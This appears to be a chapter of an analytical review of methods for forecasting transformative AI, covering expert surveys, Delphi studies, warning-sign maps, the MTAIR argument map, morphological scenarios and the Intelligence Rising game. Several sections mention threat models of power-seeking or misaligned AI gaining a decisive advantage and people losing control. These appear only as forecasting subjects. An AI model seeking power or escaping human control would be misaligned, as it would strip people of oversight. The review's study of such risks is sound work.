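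The respondents evidently had different things in mind. Their answers covered the whole range of possible percentages, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* concludes that they have "minimal value for quantitative forecasting". The spread in the answers for 2018 matters most, because saying what AI could already do required no prediction. Experts who disagreed widely about that must have counted different tasks or had different ideas of what was feasible. A forecast that the share would rise from 21.5 to 40 percent can't be scored if nobody can establish the starting figure.

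The word "feasible" causes a further problem. If a system does a task well, the task was feasible, but if no system does it, engineers may have been unable to build one, or nobody may have thought it worth the money. The evidence can therefore raise the measured share but can rarely lower it, which favours anyone who guessed high.

The 40 percent estimate was about feasibility, not adoption, and the available statistics mostly don't test it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) separates what AI systems can do, which researchers study with benchmarks and capability forecasts, from how AI spreads through the economy, which economists study. Benchmarks cover tasks chosen because they are easy to mark, not a fair sample of paid work. Employment and wage figures record what employers have done. Through 2025 they showed little overall effect from AI, with some signs of harm to young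 workers, but this doesn't count against an estimate of feasibility.

The survey paper sometimes blurs the difference between the work AI could do and the people it has replaced. Its definition of transformative AI requires AI to replace people in half of economically useful work, and the journal version's title refers to labour displacement, but the survey questions were about when AI could feasibly do the work. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60 percent of tasks in 2028, but it might still have replaced far fewer people by then than the definition requires.

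Researchers could still test the ten-year estimate more fairly before the summer of 2028. They could draw 200 tasks at random from a standard database of occupations, decide in advance what counts as a typical worker's performance, and test the best available systems on each task. A sample of that size would measure the share of tasks the systems can do at that level to within about seven percentage points either way. The result would depend on how the database divides up work, but it would be clear which set of tasks the percentage refers to.

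### The dissertation

For his doctoral research, Gruetzemacher travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries, according to *Ross Gruetzemacher*, a biography published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. His dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, examines how best to forecast transformative AI and tests a survey, interviews, the Delphi technique and bibliometric analysis, which looks for patterns in scientific publications. The interviewees included some of the world's leading experts on particular branches of AI.

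In the abstract, Gruetzemacher writes that he "developed and demonstrated" two new techniques that meet his definition of scenario mapping, and that the study was the first he knew of to demonstrate a holistic forecasting framework in any context. He also reports forecasts from two of the techniques he demonstrated, but the abstract doesn't specify which two. They may have been the survey and another conventional method rather than the mapping techniques. The abstract contains no map, number of participants or dated prediction, so it supports the claim that he tried the methods but no claim about their accuracy.

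The Delphi paper, of which he was the lead author, makes it less clear whether his framework had been demonstrated. It cites the dissertation, yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend studies to verify the framework and a similar proposal because they "have yet to be demonstrated in practice". The similar proposal was a kind of forecasting tournament. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasting, had proposed it to a US intelligence research agency in 2017 but did not get funding. The paper is consistent with the dissertation if the dissertation's demonstrations were small trials, like the development workshop with early-career researchers, and "in practice" means use by an organisation that needs the forecasts.

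### The Delphi study

Gruetzemacher used the Delphi study partly to see whether the technique could produce good questions for prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part: five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. Five of the participants had never published on AI forecasting but had helped build forecasting platforms, whereas all 17 who didn't take part had published on it. The organisers had invited two people specifically for their experience with workshops or scenario planning for AI, but only one accepted, so the panel knew much more about forecasting than about scenarios.

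It was also a thin Delphi. Participants could discuss the merged list of questions and methods anonymously in a shared document, but they left only two minor comments. The 12 who went on to score the list did so once, and never revised their scores after seeing other people's. The averages are therefore closer to a small opinion poll than to a considered consensus. Because the organisers accepted partial answers, the number of people behind each score also varies:

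| Item | Importance (people scoring) | Feasibility (people scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Question: the most probable AI development scenarios | 4.11 (9) | 2.86 (9) |
| Question: how to identify plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 (9) | 2.83 (9) |
| Question: how to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 (8) | 3.84 (8) |
| Question: how effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 (9) | 2.13 (9) |
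| Method: scenario analysis | 3.59 (9) | 4.08 (8) |
| Method: extrapolation | 4.07 (6) | 4.40 (6) |
| Method: hybrid (statistical and judgmental) | 4.52 (6) | 3.78 (5) |

With nine people and this much disagreement among them, an average could easily be off by 0.6 in either direction, so the order of the top questions means little. Validating forecasts scored 4.62 and finding plausible paths scored 4.20, but that difference is too small to show that the first matters more. The gap of 1.37 between the importance and the feasibility of finding those paths is harder to attribute to chance. The experts who scored that question thought the kind of map Dafoe had asked for would be valuable but doubted that researchers could produce one.

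But they rated scenario analysis, the obvious method for finding the paths, as quite feasible. These views are compatible because the feasibility rating covers only how easily the method can be carried out. Any competent facilitator can get a group to write scenarios in an afternoon, but the hard part is knowing whether the group has found the plausible ones.

Hybrid methods received the highest importance score of any method, but this is weak evidence for Gruetzemacher's approach. The score came from only six people, and a footnote in the paper gives the number of responses as two. If one of the six had answered 3 instead of 5, the average would have fallen from 4.52 to 4.19, below the score for identifying clear forecasting targets. "Hybrid" also meant any combination of statistics and judgment, which includes an expert adjusting a trend line by hand, so the score does not show that the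 participants wanted a directed graph. They did not rate scenario mapping because it was not on the list.

In the first round, about 60 percent of the suggested methods were statistical, 25 percent judgmental and 15 percent hybrid. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that statistical methods were suggested most often, but they cite Tetlock as a reason not to dismiss the others. He had criticised both expert judgment and scenario analysis in his books, but later supported using them for AI. Tetlock is a respected forecaster, but his change of mind is weaker evidence for these methods than a record of successful forecasts would be.

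The study's clearest recommendation was to validate forecasts. The organisers gave this the highest priority of all the questions because it scored well on feasibility as well as importance. The question of how well existing methods forecast technology also scored well, with 4.14 for importance and 4.02 for feasibility. The organisers suggested some cheap experiments. Doctoral students in AI could answer the same questions in a Delphi study as users of an online forecasting platform, so that researchers could compare the results. Several groups of students could separately develop scenarios for facial recognition or self-driving cars over the next year or two, with careful notes on how each group was led. The organisers advised people with no experience of questioning experts not to approach actual experts, who are few and may tire of being asked.

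### The test proposed for the mapping method

Gruetzemacher's 2019 plan was to test JDM's accuracy gradually, as the one-to-three-year targets in a preliminary version came due. Good early results would justify spending more on a full version. If the forecasts were no more accurate than those of existing methods, the researchers would ask whether the process had helped planners in other ways, and modify the framework. He also proposed testing the method's parts separately and trying it on subjects other than AI, where results might come sooner. He warned against relying only on toy cases.

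He wrote that work towards this was under way, but it is unclear whether anyone completed it. A pilot that started in 2020 would have had all its results by 2023, but nobody appears to have published any. The Delphi paper, published in a journal in September 2021, still listed validation among its highest priorities. Lack of money may be part of the reason, since the 2019 paper had no external funding and the method is expensive.

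Even a successful pilot would not have tested the arrows to later nodes, which are an important part of the method. Technologies one to three years away would mostly be first-order nodes, which ordinary methods can already forecast. A forecaster could get all of them right and still draw the arrows to later nodes incorrectly.

A better pilot would test the map's arrows directly by asking experts for conditional forecasts. For example, they might give a cheaper battery a 40 percent chance of arriving within a year. They might then give an electric delivery van below a certain price a 70 percent chance of following within two years if the battery arrives, but only 20 percent if it doesn't. With a few dozen such pairs, researchers could check whether the second event depended on the first as strongly as the experts thought. They could also ask a separate group to forecast the vans without drawing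 a map. If that group did just as well, the map would have added nothing to the forecast's accuracy, though it might still have helped people understand the subject.

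## Maps of warning signs and of risk scenarios

Gruetzemacher wanted a dated map of the routes to transformative AI, and nobody appears to have completed one. A government might not need such a map if it knew which few developments to watch for. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to identify these warning signs, which they named after the birds whose collapse warned coal miners of bad air.

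They saw a gap between two kinds of existing work. Forecasters focused on predicting when extreme events would happen, which gave no near-term warning. Projects that measured AI progress tracked many indicators without working out which ones mattered for governance.

### How to find a canary

The method starts from an event that someone wants to be warned about. Researchers ask experts what currently prevents it, questioning each expert only about their own field. They might ask machine learning researchers about the limits of their everyday methods, and psychologists about the human capacities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation then counts as a milestone.

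The experts then draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, but a group can choose a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. The experts can draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote when they can't agree. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, which would unlock many others, and the bottlenecks, which are the only way to reach something important.

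Cremer and Whittlestone give a hypothetical example of finding canaries for election manipulation, for which they held no interviews or workshop. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns, who might say that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology, language development and evolutionary biology would then map what a more convincing bot requires. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that sentiment analysis, the recognition of opinion and emotion in text, could turn out to be a canary.

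Their second illustration used real data. Its target was high-level machine intelligence, a close relative of AGI, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. But the two researchers drew the arrows themselves, so the experts never debated the dependencies, which is the main point of the method. They call the resulting map "far from definitive" and tentatively propose three canaries:

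| Proposed canary | What it should unlock | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding: splitting an input into separate parts and letting one symbol stand for many things, as x does in algebra | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory | Models have strong grammar and mathematics, but behaviour alone doesn't show whether they use such representations |
| Flexible memory: storing, recognising and reusing knowledge | Continual learning, revising old interpretations | Partly passed, since models can keep and search notes, but this is not the same as learning continually |
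| Positing unobservables: using concepts that a scene doesn't show directly, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes | Largely passed for text and ordinary images |

### What the canaries would have told a government

The election canary gave no useful warning. Language models already handled sentiment analysis well in 2021, and they can now hold long conversations that many people would take for a human's. These abilities alone don't show that elections have become easier to manipulate, because a campaign also has to reach voters and win their trust.

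The variable-binding canary has a different problem, because it describes how a system works internally, while most tests measure what a system can do. A canary is useful only if people can observe it before the thing it warns of. Models became good at grammar and mathematics, the abilities this canary was supposed to precede, before anyone had settled whether they represent the world using variable binding. Perhaps they do and nobody could detect it in time, or perhaps those abilities never required it and the map's arrows were wrong.

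The map also has no obvious place for the main source of recent progress, which was training larger models on more data and then training them further with reinforcement learning. Many of the listed faculties improved together. A government that tracked the size of training runs would probably have had better warning than one that tracked these three faculties.

The three canaries were a tentative illustration and, unsurprisingly, no government or AI company appears to have used them as triggers for a policy. Some AI developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds, but these thresholds usually describe a dangerous ability itself, such as helping someone make a weapon, rather than an earlier step towards it.

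Cremer and Whittlestone wanted canaries to start a public debate. They suggest that when one appears, the citizens most likely to be affected should deliberate with experts, and cite Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as evidence that this can work. But they don't say who would have to act on the result. The response to a canary needs to be agreed in advance, as it was for miners, who knew to leave when the bird collapsed.

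Cremer and Whittlestone would rather have false alarms than miss something important, so they favour a low bar for calling a milestone a canary. But the number of arrows is an unreliable basis for that decision, because it depends on how finely the experts divide the map. If they split mathematical reasoning into algebra, geometry and probability, its prerequisite gains two outgoing arrows without becoming more important. The graph also has no timescale, so a canary could come ten years or a month before the event. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend that later studies add estimates of these delays.

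### Mapping a disagreement

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped arguments instead of technologies. It began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, with volunteers from elsewhere, including Gruetzemacher. It extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main disagreements about AI safety. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the aim was to chart what people who debate AI catastrophe believe, what they are unsure of and where they disagree, and to show how each of these points affects the others.

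The map's inputs include progress in hardware, AI research and neuroscience, along with analogies such as human evolution. These feed into questions about how AGI could arrive, how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether its goals would match its developers' intentions. The last nodes are catastrophes, including one where a misaligned AI gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and another where people gradually lose control.

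An arrow in this map means that information about one node should change the probability of the next, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, someone may think that the speed at which human intelligence evolved is evidence about how quickly AI could improve, even though human evolution won't cause AI to improve quickly. MTAIR's map is a directed graph but not a scenario map in Gruetzemacher's sense, because his arrows stand for causes.

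Suppose three researchers answer a chain of questions, each assuming that the answer to the one before was yes:

| Question | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI pursue goals on its own initiative? | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Will it then improve itself very quickly? | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Will that lead to catastrophe? | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe by this route | 20% | 2% | 20% |

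A and B's overall estimates differ by a factor of ten only because they answer the last question differently, so debating self-improvement would not bring them closer. A and C agree on the total but disagree about both steps that lead up to the catastrophe, so new evidence about how quickly AI can improve itself could make their totals diverge. Asking all three only for a final number would not show where they disagree.

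### What became of MTAIR's numbers

The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and run Monte Carlo simulations, as in JDM. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that the team first had to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same words. They asked people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices, though at that point they had tried this only within the team. They also wondered whether the map itself might be more valuable than any numbers they put into it.

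The 2022 report describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can take probability estimates. Nobody appears to have published a version of the whole map filled in with outside experts' estimates. The laboratory had funded the project for only one year, and the project's members then relied on smaller grants and volunteer work.

Later work was narrower. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive model built around one argument, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. The paper says that the field has perhaps five partly overlapping worldviews, and that their arguments often rest on concepts that don't fit together in one model. It also reports that people who discussed the model wanted to give more weight to evidence from outside the argument, such as the fact that investors in financial markets did not seem to expect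 transformative AI soon.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis about automating MTAIR's work with language models, estimates that formalising a single argument takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time. It also says that updating a model meant rebuilding most of it, and that using one required specialised software. Writing the probabilities down does let readers check the arithmetic, which they couldn't do if the argument were only in words. For example, the chapter restates Carlsmith's argument as six premises with probabilities of 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 percent, and gives an overall risk of about 5 percent. This is a small error, since the six numbers multiply to 6.4 percent.

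### How combinations multiply

In morphological analysis, a scenario takes one value from every dimension of the problem, so the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten dimensions with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, and an eleventh would raise the total to almost 49 million. Reviewing just the ten-dimension set at one minute per scenario would take more than 18 years of nonstop work.

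A consistency check makes this manageable because experts judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs, and each pair of dimensions has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so the experts have only 1,125 pairs to judge. If they reject one, they remove all 390,625 combinations that contain it.

The number of combinations that remain depends heavily on how strict the experts are, because a combination survives only if all 45 of its pairs do. If the experts reject 10 percent of the pairs, spread at random, about 85,000 combinations remain (0.9⁴⁵ is roughly 0.0087). If they reject 20 percent, about 425 remain. Two careful groups could easily differ by that much in the share of pairs they reject.

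Some pairs are impossible by definition. AI that barely improves on today's systems can't also turn itself into a superintelligence within days. Other pairs only look odd, such as an arms race combined with strong international governance. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during their own arms race. A group that rejected this pair would remove every future in which rivals race and still accept inspections, and readers of the finished scenarios couldn't tell that those futures had been removed.

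### Kilian's study

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied a version of this method to AI. It used 14 dimensions, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the AI paradigm behind it, who develops it, how widely it spreads and how countries compete. Each dimension has three or four possible states, called conditions. The paper gives the total as 47 conditions but lists only 46. Its calculation of the number of combinations also implies 46, since it uses four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three (4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544).

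They then surveyed people from AI companies, universities, risk research groups and online forums about AI safety. They received 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on its impact on society and security. Respondents rated their own expertise, and the answers of those with only basic knowledge varied most. Here are the average ratings for three dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high impact means more danger:

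| Dimension | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until advanced AI | Under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Transition | Slow | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Moderate, competitive | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Fast | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Paradigm | Current methods | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| | New approach | 0.60 | 0.34 |
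| | Hybrid of the two | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Respondents considered an ecosystem of many interacting AI systems (0.66) more likely than a single AGI (0.51), and thought several leading companies were more likely to make the breakthroughs (0.66) than one laboratory or government programme (0.38). Kilian and colleagues interpret this as a move away from the older picture of one system that suddenly outgrows all others. Respondents also worried more than the researchers had expected about AI systems that seek power or influence, rating this 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact.

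These ratings are not probabilities, although the paper sometimes writes them as percentages. The three timelines are mutually exclusive, but their likelihoods add up to 1.51. Kilian also called the survey "rather ambiguous" in a reply to a comment on his call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, and said it had taught him a lot about what not to do.

### From 15 million combinations to four stories

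The researchers examined pairs of conditions rather than the 15 million combinations, and gave each pair the average of its two likelihood ratings. AGI has a rating of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these were probabilities, 0.53 would be impossible, because the chance of both happening can't exceed the chance of the less likely one, 0.51. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.28. Averaging also doesn't account for whether one condition makes the other more or less likely, which a map's arrows are supposed to show.

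Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs of conditions remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. But 46 conditions can form only 1,035 different pairs, of which 981 combine different dimensions, so the 1,120 must include some pairs more than once. The paper doesn't list the rejected pairs, which means readers can't check the judgments behind them.

They grouped the pairs with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into clusters with similar values. The user chooses the number of clusters, and they settled on four. They then matched the conditions to the clusters and wrote a story for each:

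| Scenario | Main features | Advanced AI arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow progress, isolated countries, widely available AI, cyberattacks | Over 40 years |
| Accelerating Change | Competing companies, powerful monopolies, institutions that can't keep up | 20 to 40 years |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General ability emerges from many connected AI systems | 20 to 40 years |
| Emergence | Arms race, sudden takeoff in one Asian project, power-seeking AI | Under 20 years |

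The algorithm groups pairs that people rated similarly, whether or not they would occur together. This is clearest in the Emergence scenario, which combines a fast transition, a short timeline, current methods, unused computing power, an arms race, a single developer, power-seeking AI and an origin in Asia. Each of these has the highest impact rating in its dimension. The scenario is therefore close to a list of what respondents feared most, and the method does not show that these conditions would occur together.

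Events since 2022 have combined features of two of the four scenarios. Current methods have advanced quickly, as in Emergence, but several competing companies, most of them American, lead the field, as in Accelerating Change. That mixture was among the 15 million combinations, but the clustering split it between the two scenarios, so someone who planned for each scenario separately could have missed it.

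Other teams select their scenarios more openly. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) combines morphological analysis with expert consultation to produce five scenarios, and its publisher, the Centre for Future Generations, explains that it chose those most relevant to policymakers. The UK government built its scenarios for 2030 from five critical uncertainties, which keeps the number of combinations much lower. These choices also depend on judgment, but readers can see the criterion and dispute it.

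### Do scenarios need probabilities?

Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that governments should not depend on one forecast of how advanced AI will arrive, because experts disagree too much. It recommends scenario planning, which means setting out several plausible scenarios and examining which strategies would work in each. Officials who choose a strategy that does well in only one scenario should at least know that they are betting on that scenario.

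The usual objection is that scenarios without numbers don't tell officials what to do when strategies conflict. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* argues that they offer "limited action guidance". A government with money for either chip monitoring or defences against cyberattacks has to decide which scenario deserves more attention, but four scenarios described at equal length can look equally likely.

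Detail adds to the problem, because a detailed story is easier to believe than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable. If a story specifies 14 independent conditions, each with a 60 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them will is less than one in a thousand. Planners can avoid this mistake by treating the story as one example of a wide range of similar futures, but they then have to say which details matter.

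Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that a monitoring programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage, but only if AI advances suddenly. On those figures alone, the programme is worth funding if the chance of a sudden advance is above 10 percent. An official who believes the chance is 20 percent and another who believes it is 60 percent can both vote for it, so they don't need an exact probability. They need better estimates only when some of them put the chance above 10 percent and others put it below.

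Where past data exist, analysts can also estimate the expected loss from a scenario. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* divides a risk such as cybercrime into scenarios, then estimates for each how often someone attempts it, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success does. For example, with 50 attempts a year, a 2 percent success rate and $10 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Companies and police forces have records of cyberattacks on which to base these estimates. Nobody has such records for the arrival of transformative AI, so an expected loss calculated this way would rest on guesses.

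Conditional trees are a method for applying probabilities to warning signs. Forecasters estimate the chance of a distant outcome, then say how they would revise it if a nearer event did or didn't happen. The thesis chapter describes a 2024 study by McCaslin and colleagues in which experts put the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 17 percent. They would raise this to 23.4 percent if people saw a serious warning of power-seeking AI by 2050, and lower it to 10.5 percent if they didn't. By the study's measure, questions chosen this way were nine times as informative as those on a standard forecasting platform.

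Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries could also be ranked by how far each would move a forecast, instead of by how many arrows leave it. This would avoid the problem of splitting one milestone into three. But the ranking would still depend on the experts' own beliefs, so it wouldn't show whether they would be right to change their forecasts.

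## Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI futures

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build advanced AI over roughly a decade. A facilitator decides what their actions lead to. A conditional tree records how experts would revise a forecast after a warning sign, while players in the game act out how a rival government might respond to that sign. Gruetzemacher's 2019 framework had included a place for such a game, and he developed this one with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, James Fox of Oxford and others.

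The game descends from wargames, which Prussians developed in the late eighteenth century to teach military strategy. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, argue that role-play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, nobody can list all the options, and many large organisations may have to work together. They also cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did very badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position, but groups that took on the roles and interacted did much better. The researchers could compare those predictions with actual decisions. Nobody can do that yet for a race to advanced AI, so the research is a reason to try role-play but doesn't show that it is accurate here.

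### How a game works

According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the project grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well". For the first two years, players could take any role and attempt anything. Avin and colleagues asked them to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one in ten of their actions would be something they considered only 10 percent likely. A 2019 workshop produced fixed teams and rules for research.

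The standard game has four teams: the United States, China, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each team has a budget and hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber power. A round covers two years. In each round, a team takes two actions, which can be anything from a treaty offer to a naval blockade, and assigns its AI talent to research or new products. The teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose. They can keep their research and one of their two actions secret.

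*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for Intelligence Rising players, explains that the facilitator settles actions by rolling several six-sided dice and counting each 5 or 6 as a success. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with one unit has a 33 percent chance of succeeding, one with three units has 70 percent, and one with six has 91 percent. No rulebook could cover every action that players invent, so the facilitator also has to judge what an action would require and what follows from it.

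A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full round, or if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if someone develops either technology without enough safety work. A final roll usually determines whether the AI is safe, even when every party has kept an agreement to wait for strong evidence of safety.

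### The technology tree as a scenario map

The technology tree is a small directed graph of technologies. An arrow means that a team must make progress on the earlier technology before it can work on the later one. Each technology unlocks products and capabilities. In the players' slides, for example, a first-level language model makes automated propaganda possible, which adds a point of soft power.

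The 2020 tree offered so many options that players often chose at random or took the first acceptable one. The designers later reduced it to two lanes with four levels. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth level, research leads to either AGI or comprehensive AI services. The lanes closely resemble language interfaces and decision engines, the starting nodes in the earlier four-node map.

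Participants draw the arrows in scenario network mapping, but the designers of Intelligence Rising drew them in advance, so even hundreds of games could not reveal a route that the designers had missed. But the game lets technology and politics affect each other, an interaction that judgmental distillation mapping handles poorly. For example, if China blockades Taiwan, American companies lose chips, their research slows and the next technology arrives later. Each game is a little like one run of a Monte Carlo simulation, except that people rather than a computer decide where the research effort goes.

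The dates in a game are not forecasts, because the designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to show players that it could surprise them and partly to keep the politics familiar. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) judged that this faster pace had proved surprisingly accurate through 2024. But they don't compare the tree with events level by level, and a tree this coarse is easy to match loosely to events. They also acknowledge that start-ups appear in the game only as occasional shocks, although small companies were making some of the best AI products.

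### The study of 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence, but they have forms for only 17 games. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators separately answered three questions, including which storylines kept recurring, and then met to group their answers.

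The results are therefore the shared impressions of three people who had helped design the game. The facilitators had also exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. They published no totals from the forms and mostly described frequencies in words:

| What happened | How often | What the rules contributed |
|---|---|---|
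| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always | A team can win by building the most advanced AI safely |
| States raced through companies they backed | Most games | Companies have an advantage in research |
| The trailing side attacked the leader | "Quite a few games" | A rival's success can end the game |
| China seized chip factories in Taiwan | About a third of the most recent games | The facilitator decides how much this slows research |
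| Parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly | Few games, usually with at least one defection | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game | Doing so can earn soft power |
| A team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety | Never | The facilitator offered the choice in almost all games |

Conflicts between corporate and national interests varied by country. Chinese government and company players often planned together as one team. American companies usually sided with their government too, but wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and acted without its knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. When the US government partnered with a company, the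 company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the AI. Companies also spent a lot of time telling governments that safety mattered, but neglected it themselves near the end of the game.

### What the players did and what the rules did

Some of these patterns come largely from the rules. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth round. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulate or plan early. The fall in stability shows that government players seldom acted early enough, but its size depends on numbers the designers chose.

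The finding that nationalisation is easier in China is closer to an assumption, because the facilitator requires extra rolls when the US government tries to take over a company, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Similarly, the facilitators observed that military conflict never improved the end of a game, but they decided what each conflict did to data centres, researchers and safety work. These judgments may be reasonable, but the games are not independent evidence for them.

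Arithmetic partly explains two other patterns. More than one team often develops the most advanced AI in the last round. Each of these teams then rolls separately for safety, and the story goes badly if any of them fails. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three. Likewise, if four parties to a treaty are each 80 percent likely to comply, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent, so "usually at least one defection" is compatible with most players keeping their word.

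The close cooperation on the Chinese side came more from the players. The facilitators had presented the government and the company as separate teams, and nobody told them to plan together. Most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Their behaviour reflects how they imagined China, and Chinese officials and executives might behave quite differently.

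The same caution applies to the report that, in the games, China took safety at least as seriously as the United States did. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning a race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They reasoned that losing on those terms would be far better than a global catastrophe. That argument doesn't depend on the games. The facilitators may have found it more convincing partly because they had watched mostly Western players portray a responsible China, but that would be a poor reason.

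No team delayed deployment for safety, even when the facilitator explicitly offered the chance to wait. Players often knew and cared about the risks. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. All five conference games took place at effective altruism gatherings, where concern about AI risk is common.

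One explanation is that competition can overcome good intentions, as it might in a real company. Another is that the players knew the game was about to end. Waiting could lose a team its chance to win, and deploying unsafe AI did the players no real harm and let them find out how the story ended. Some groups paused development earlier in the game, before anyone reached AGI, and the facilitators report that this often led to better outcomes. Since players were willing to slow down in some circumstances, the timing and scoring are worth investigating.

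Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one rule at a time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this type of policy game, which the researcher Elizabeth Bartels calls an "alternative conditions" game. In some groups, all teams could earn an extra victory by reaching the end without a catastrophe. Other groups could play without knowing which round will be the last. If teams still never delayed deployment, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the game's rules.

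One such comparison may already be possible. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on newer research into governing advanced AI, and they excluded games that used it from the study. The facilitators had noticed that players in government struggled to invent effective regulations. If governments acted earlier in the newer games, a shortage of ideas was probably part of the problem. If they were just as slow, the more likely cause is the pace of the game or the players' other priorities, such as winning the next election.

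### Training and hypotheses

CSER lists three purposes for the game: to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible, to teach lessons from AI governance research, and to study how people think about conflicts over AI. The designers' case for it therefore doesn't depend mainly on its accuracy. Avin and colleagues wanted AI developers and policy professionals to learn from simulated mistakes. A player who spends four hours on a careful plan and then loses it to a cyberattack learns that security matters and that other people can ruin a good strategy. That lesson is useful even if such attacks are more common in the game than in reality.

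The game is also meant to persuade, since one of its stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks. This is acceptable in training if players know which assumptions they are being asked to accept, and Avin and colleagues say they point out the unusually fast timeline in every debriefing. Persuasion is a bigger problem when the same games are used as evidence about how dangerous a race would be.

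The game has produced some hypotheses that are specific enough to investigate. The facilitators came to believe that a state about to lose the race might attack, and that an agreement guaranteeing each side's independence could make this less likely. Researchers could ask officials how they would respond, with and without such a guarantee, to signs that a rival was close to deploying transformative AI. They could also study what states did in the past when they expected a rival to gain a decisive weapon. A scenario map could include the attack as a node, with arrows from the events that preceded it in play. The forms describe the early, middle, late and final stages of 17 games, and the team could combine these stories into a network, but the study doesn't do this.

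How much players learn is still uncertain. The facilitators saw large changes in some players' beliefs, but they based this on conversations during and just after the games. CSER describes surveys before and after play, but in February 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues said the more rigorous evaluation was still in progress. The surveys could show whether players changed their minds, but it would take a much longer study to find out whether they later made better decisions.

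### Companies and officials

The 43 games included four for AI companies, two for insurers and seven for think tanks or other nonprofits. Most of the rest were for universities, training courses and student groups. The list has no category for government clients, so the study provides little evidence of how serving officials would play.

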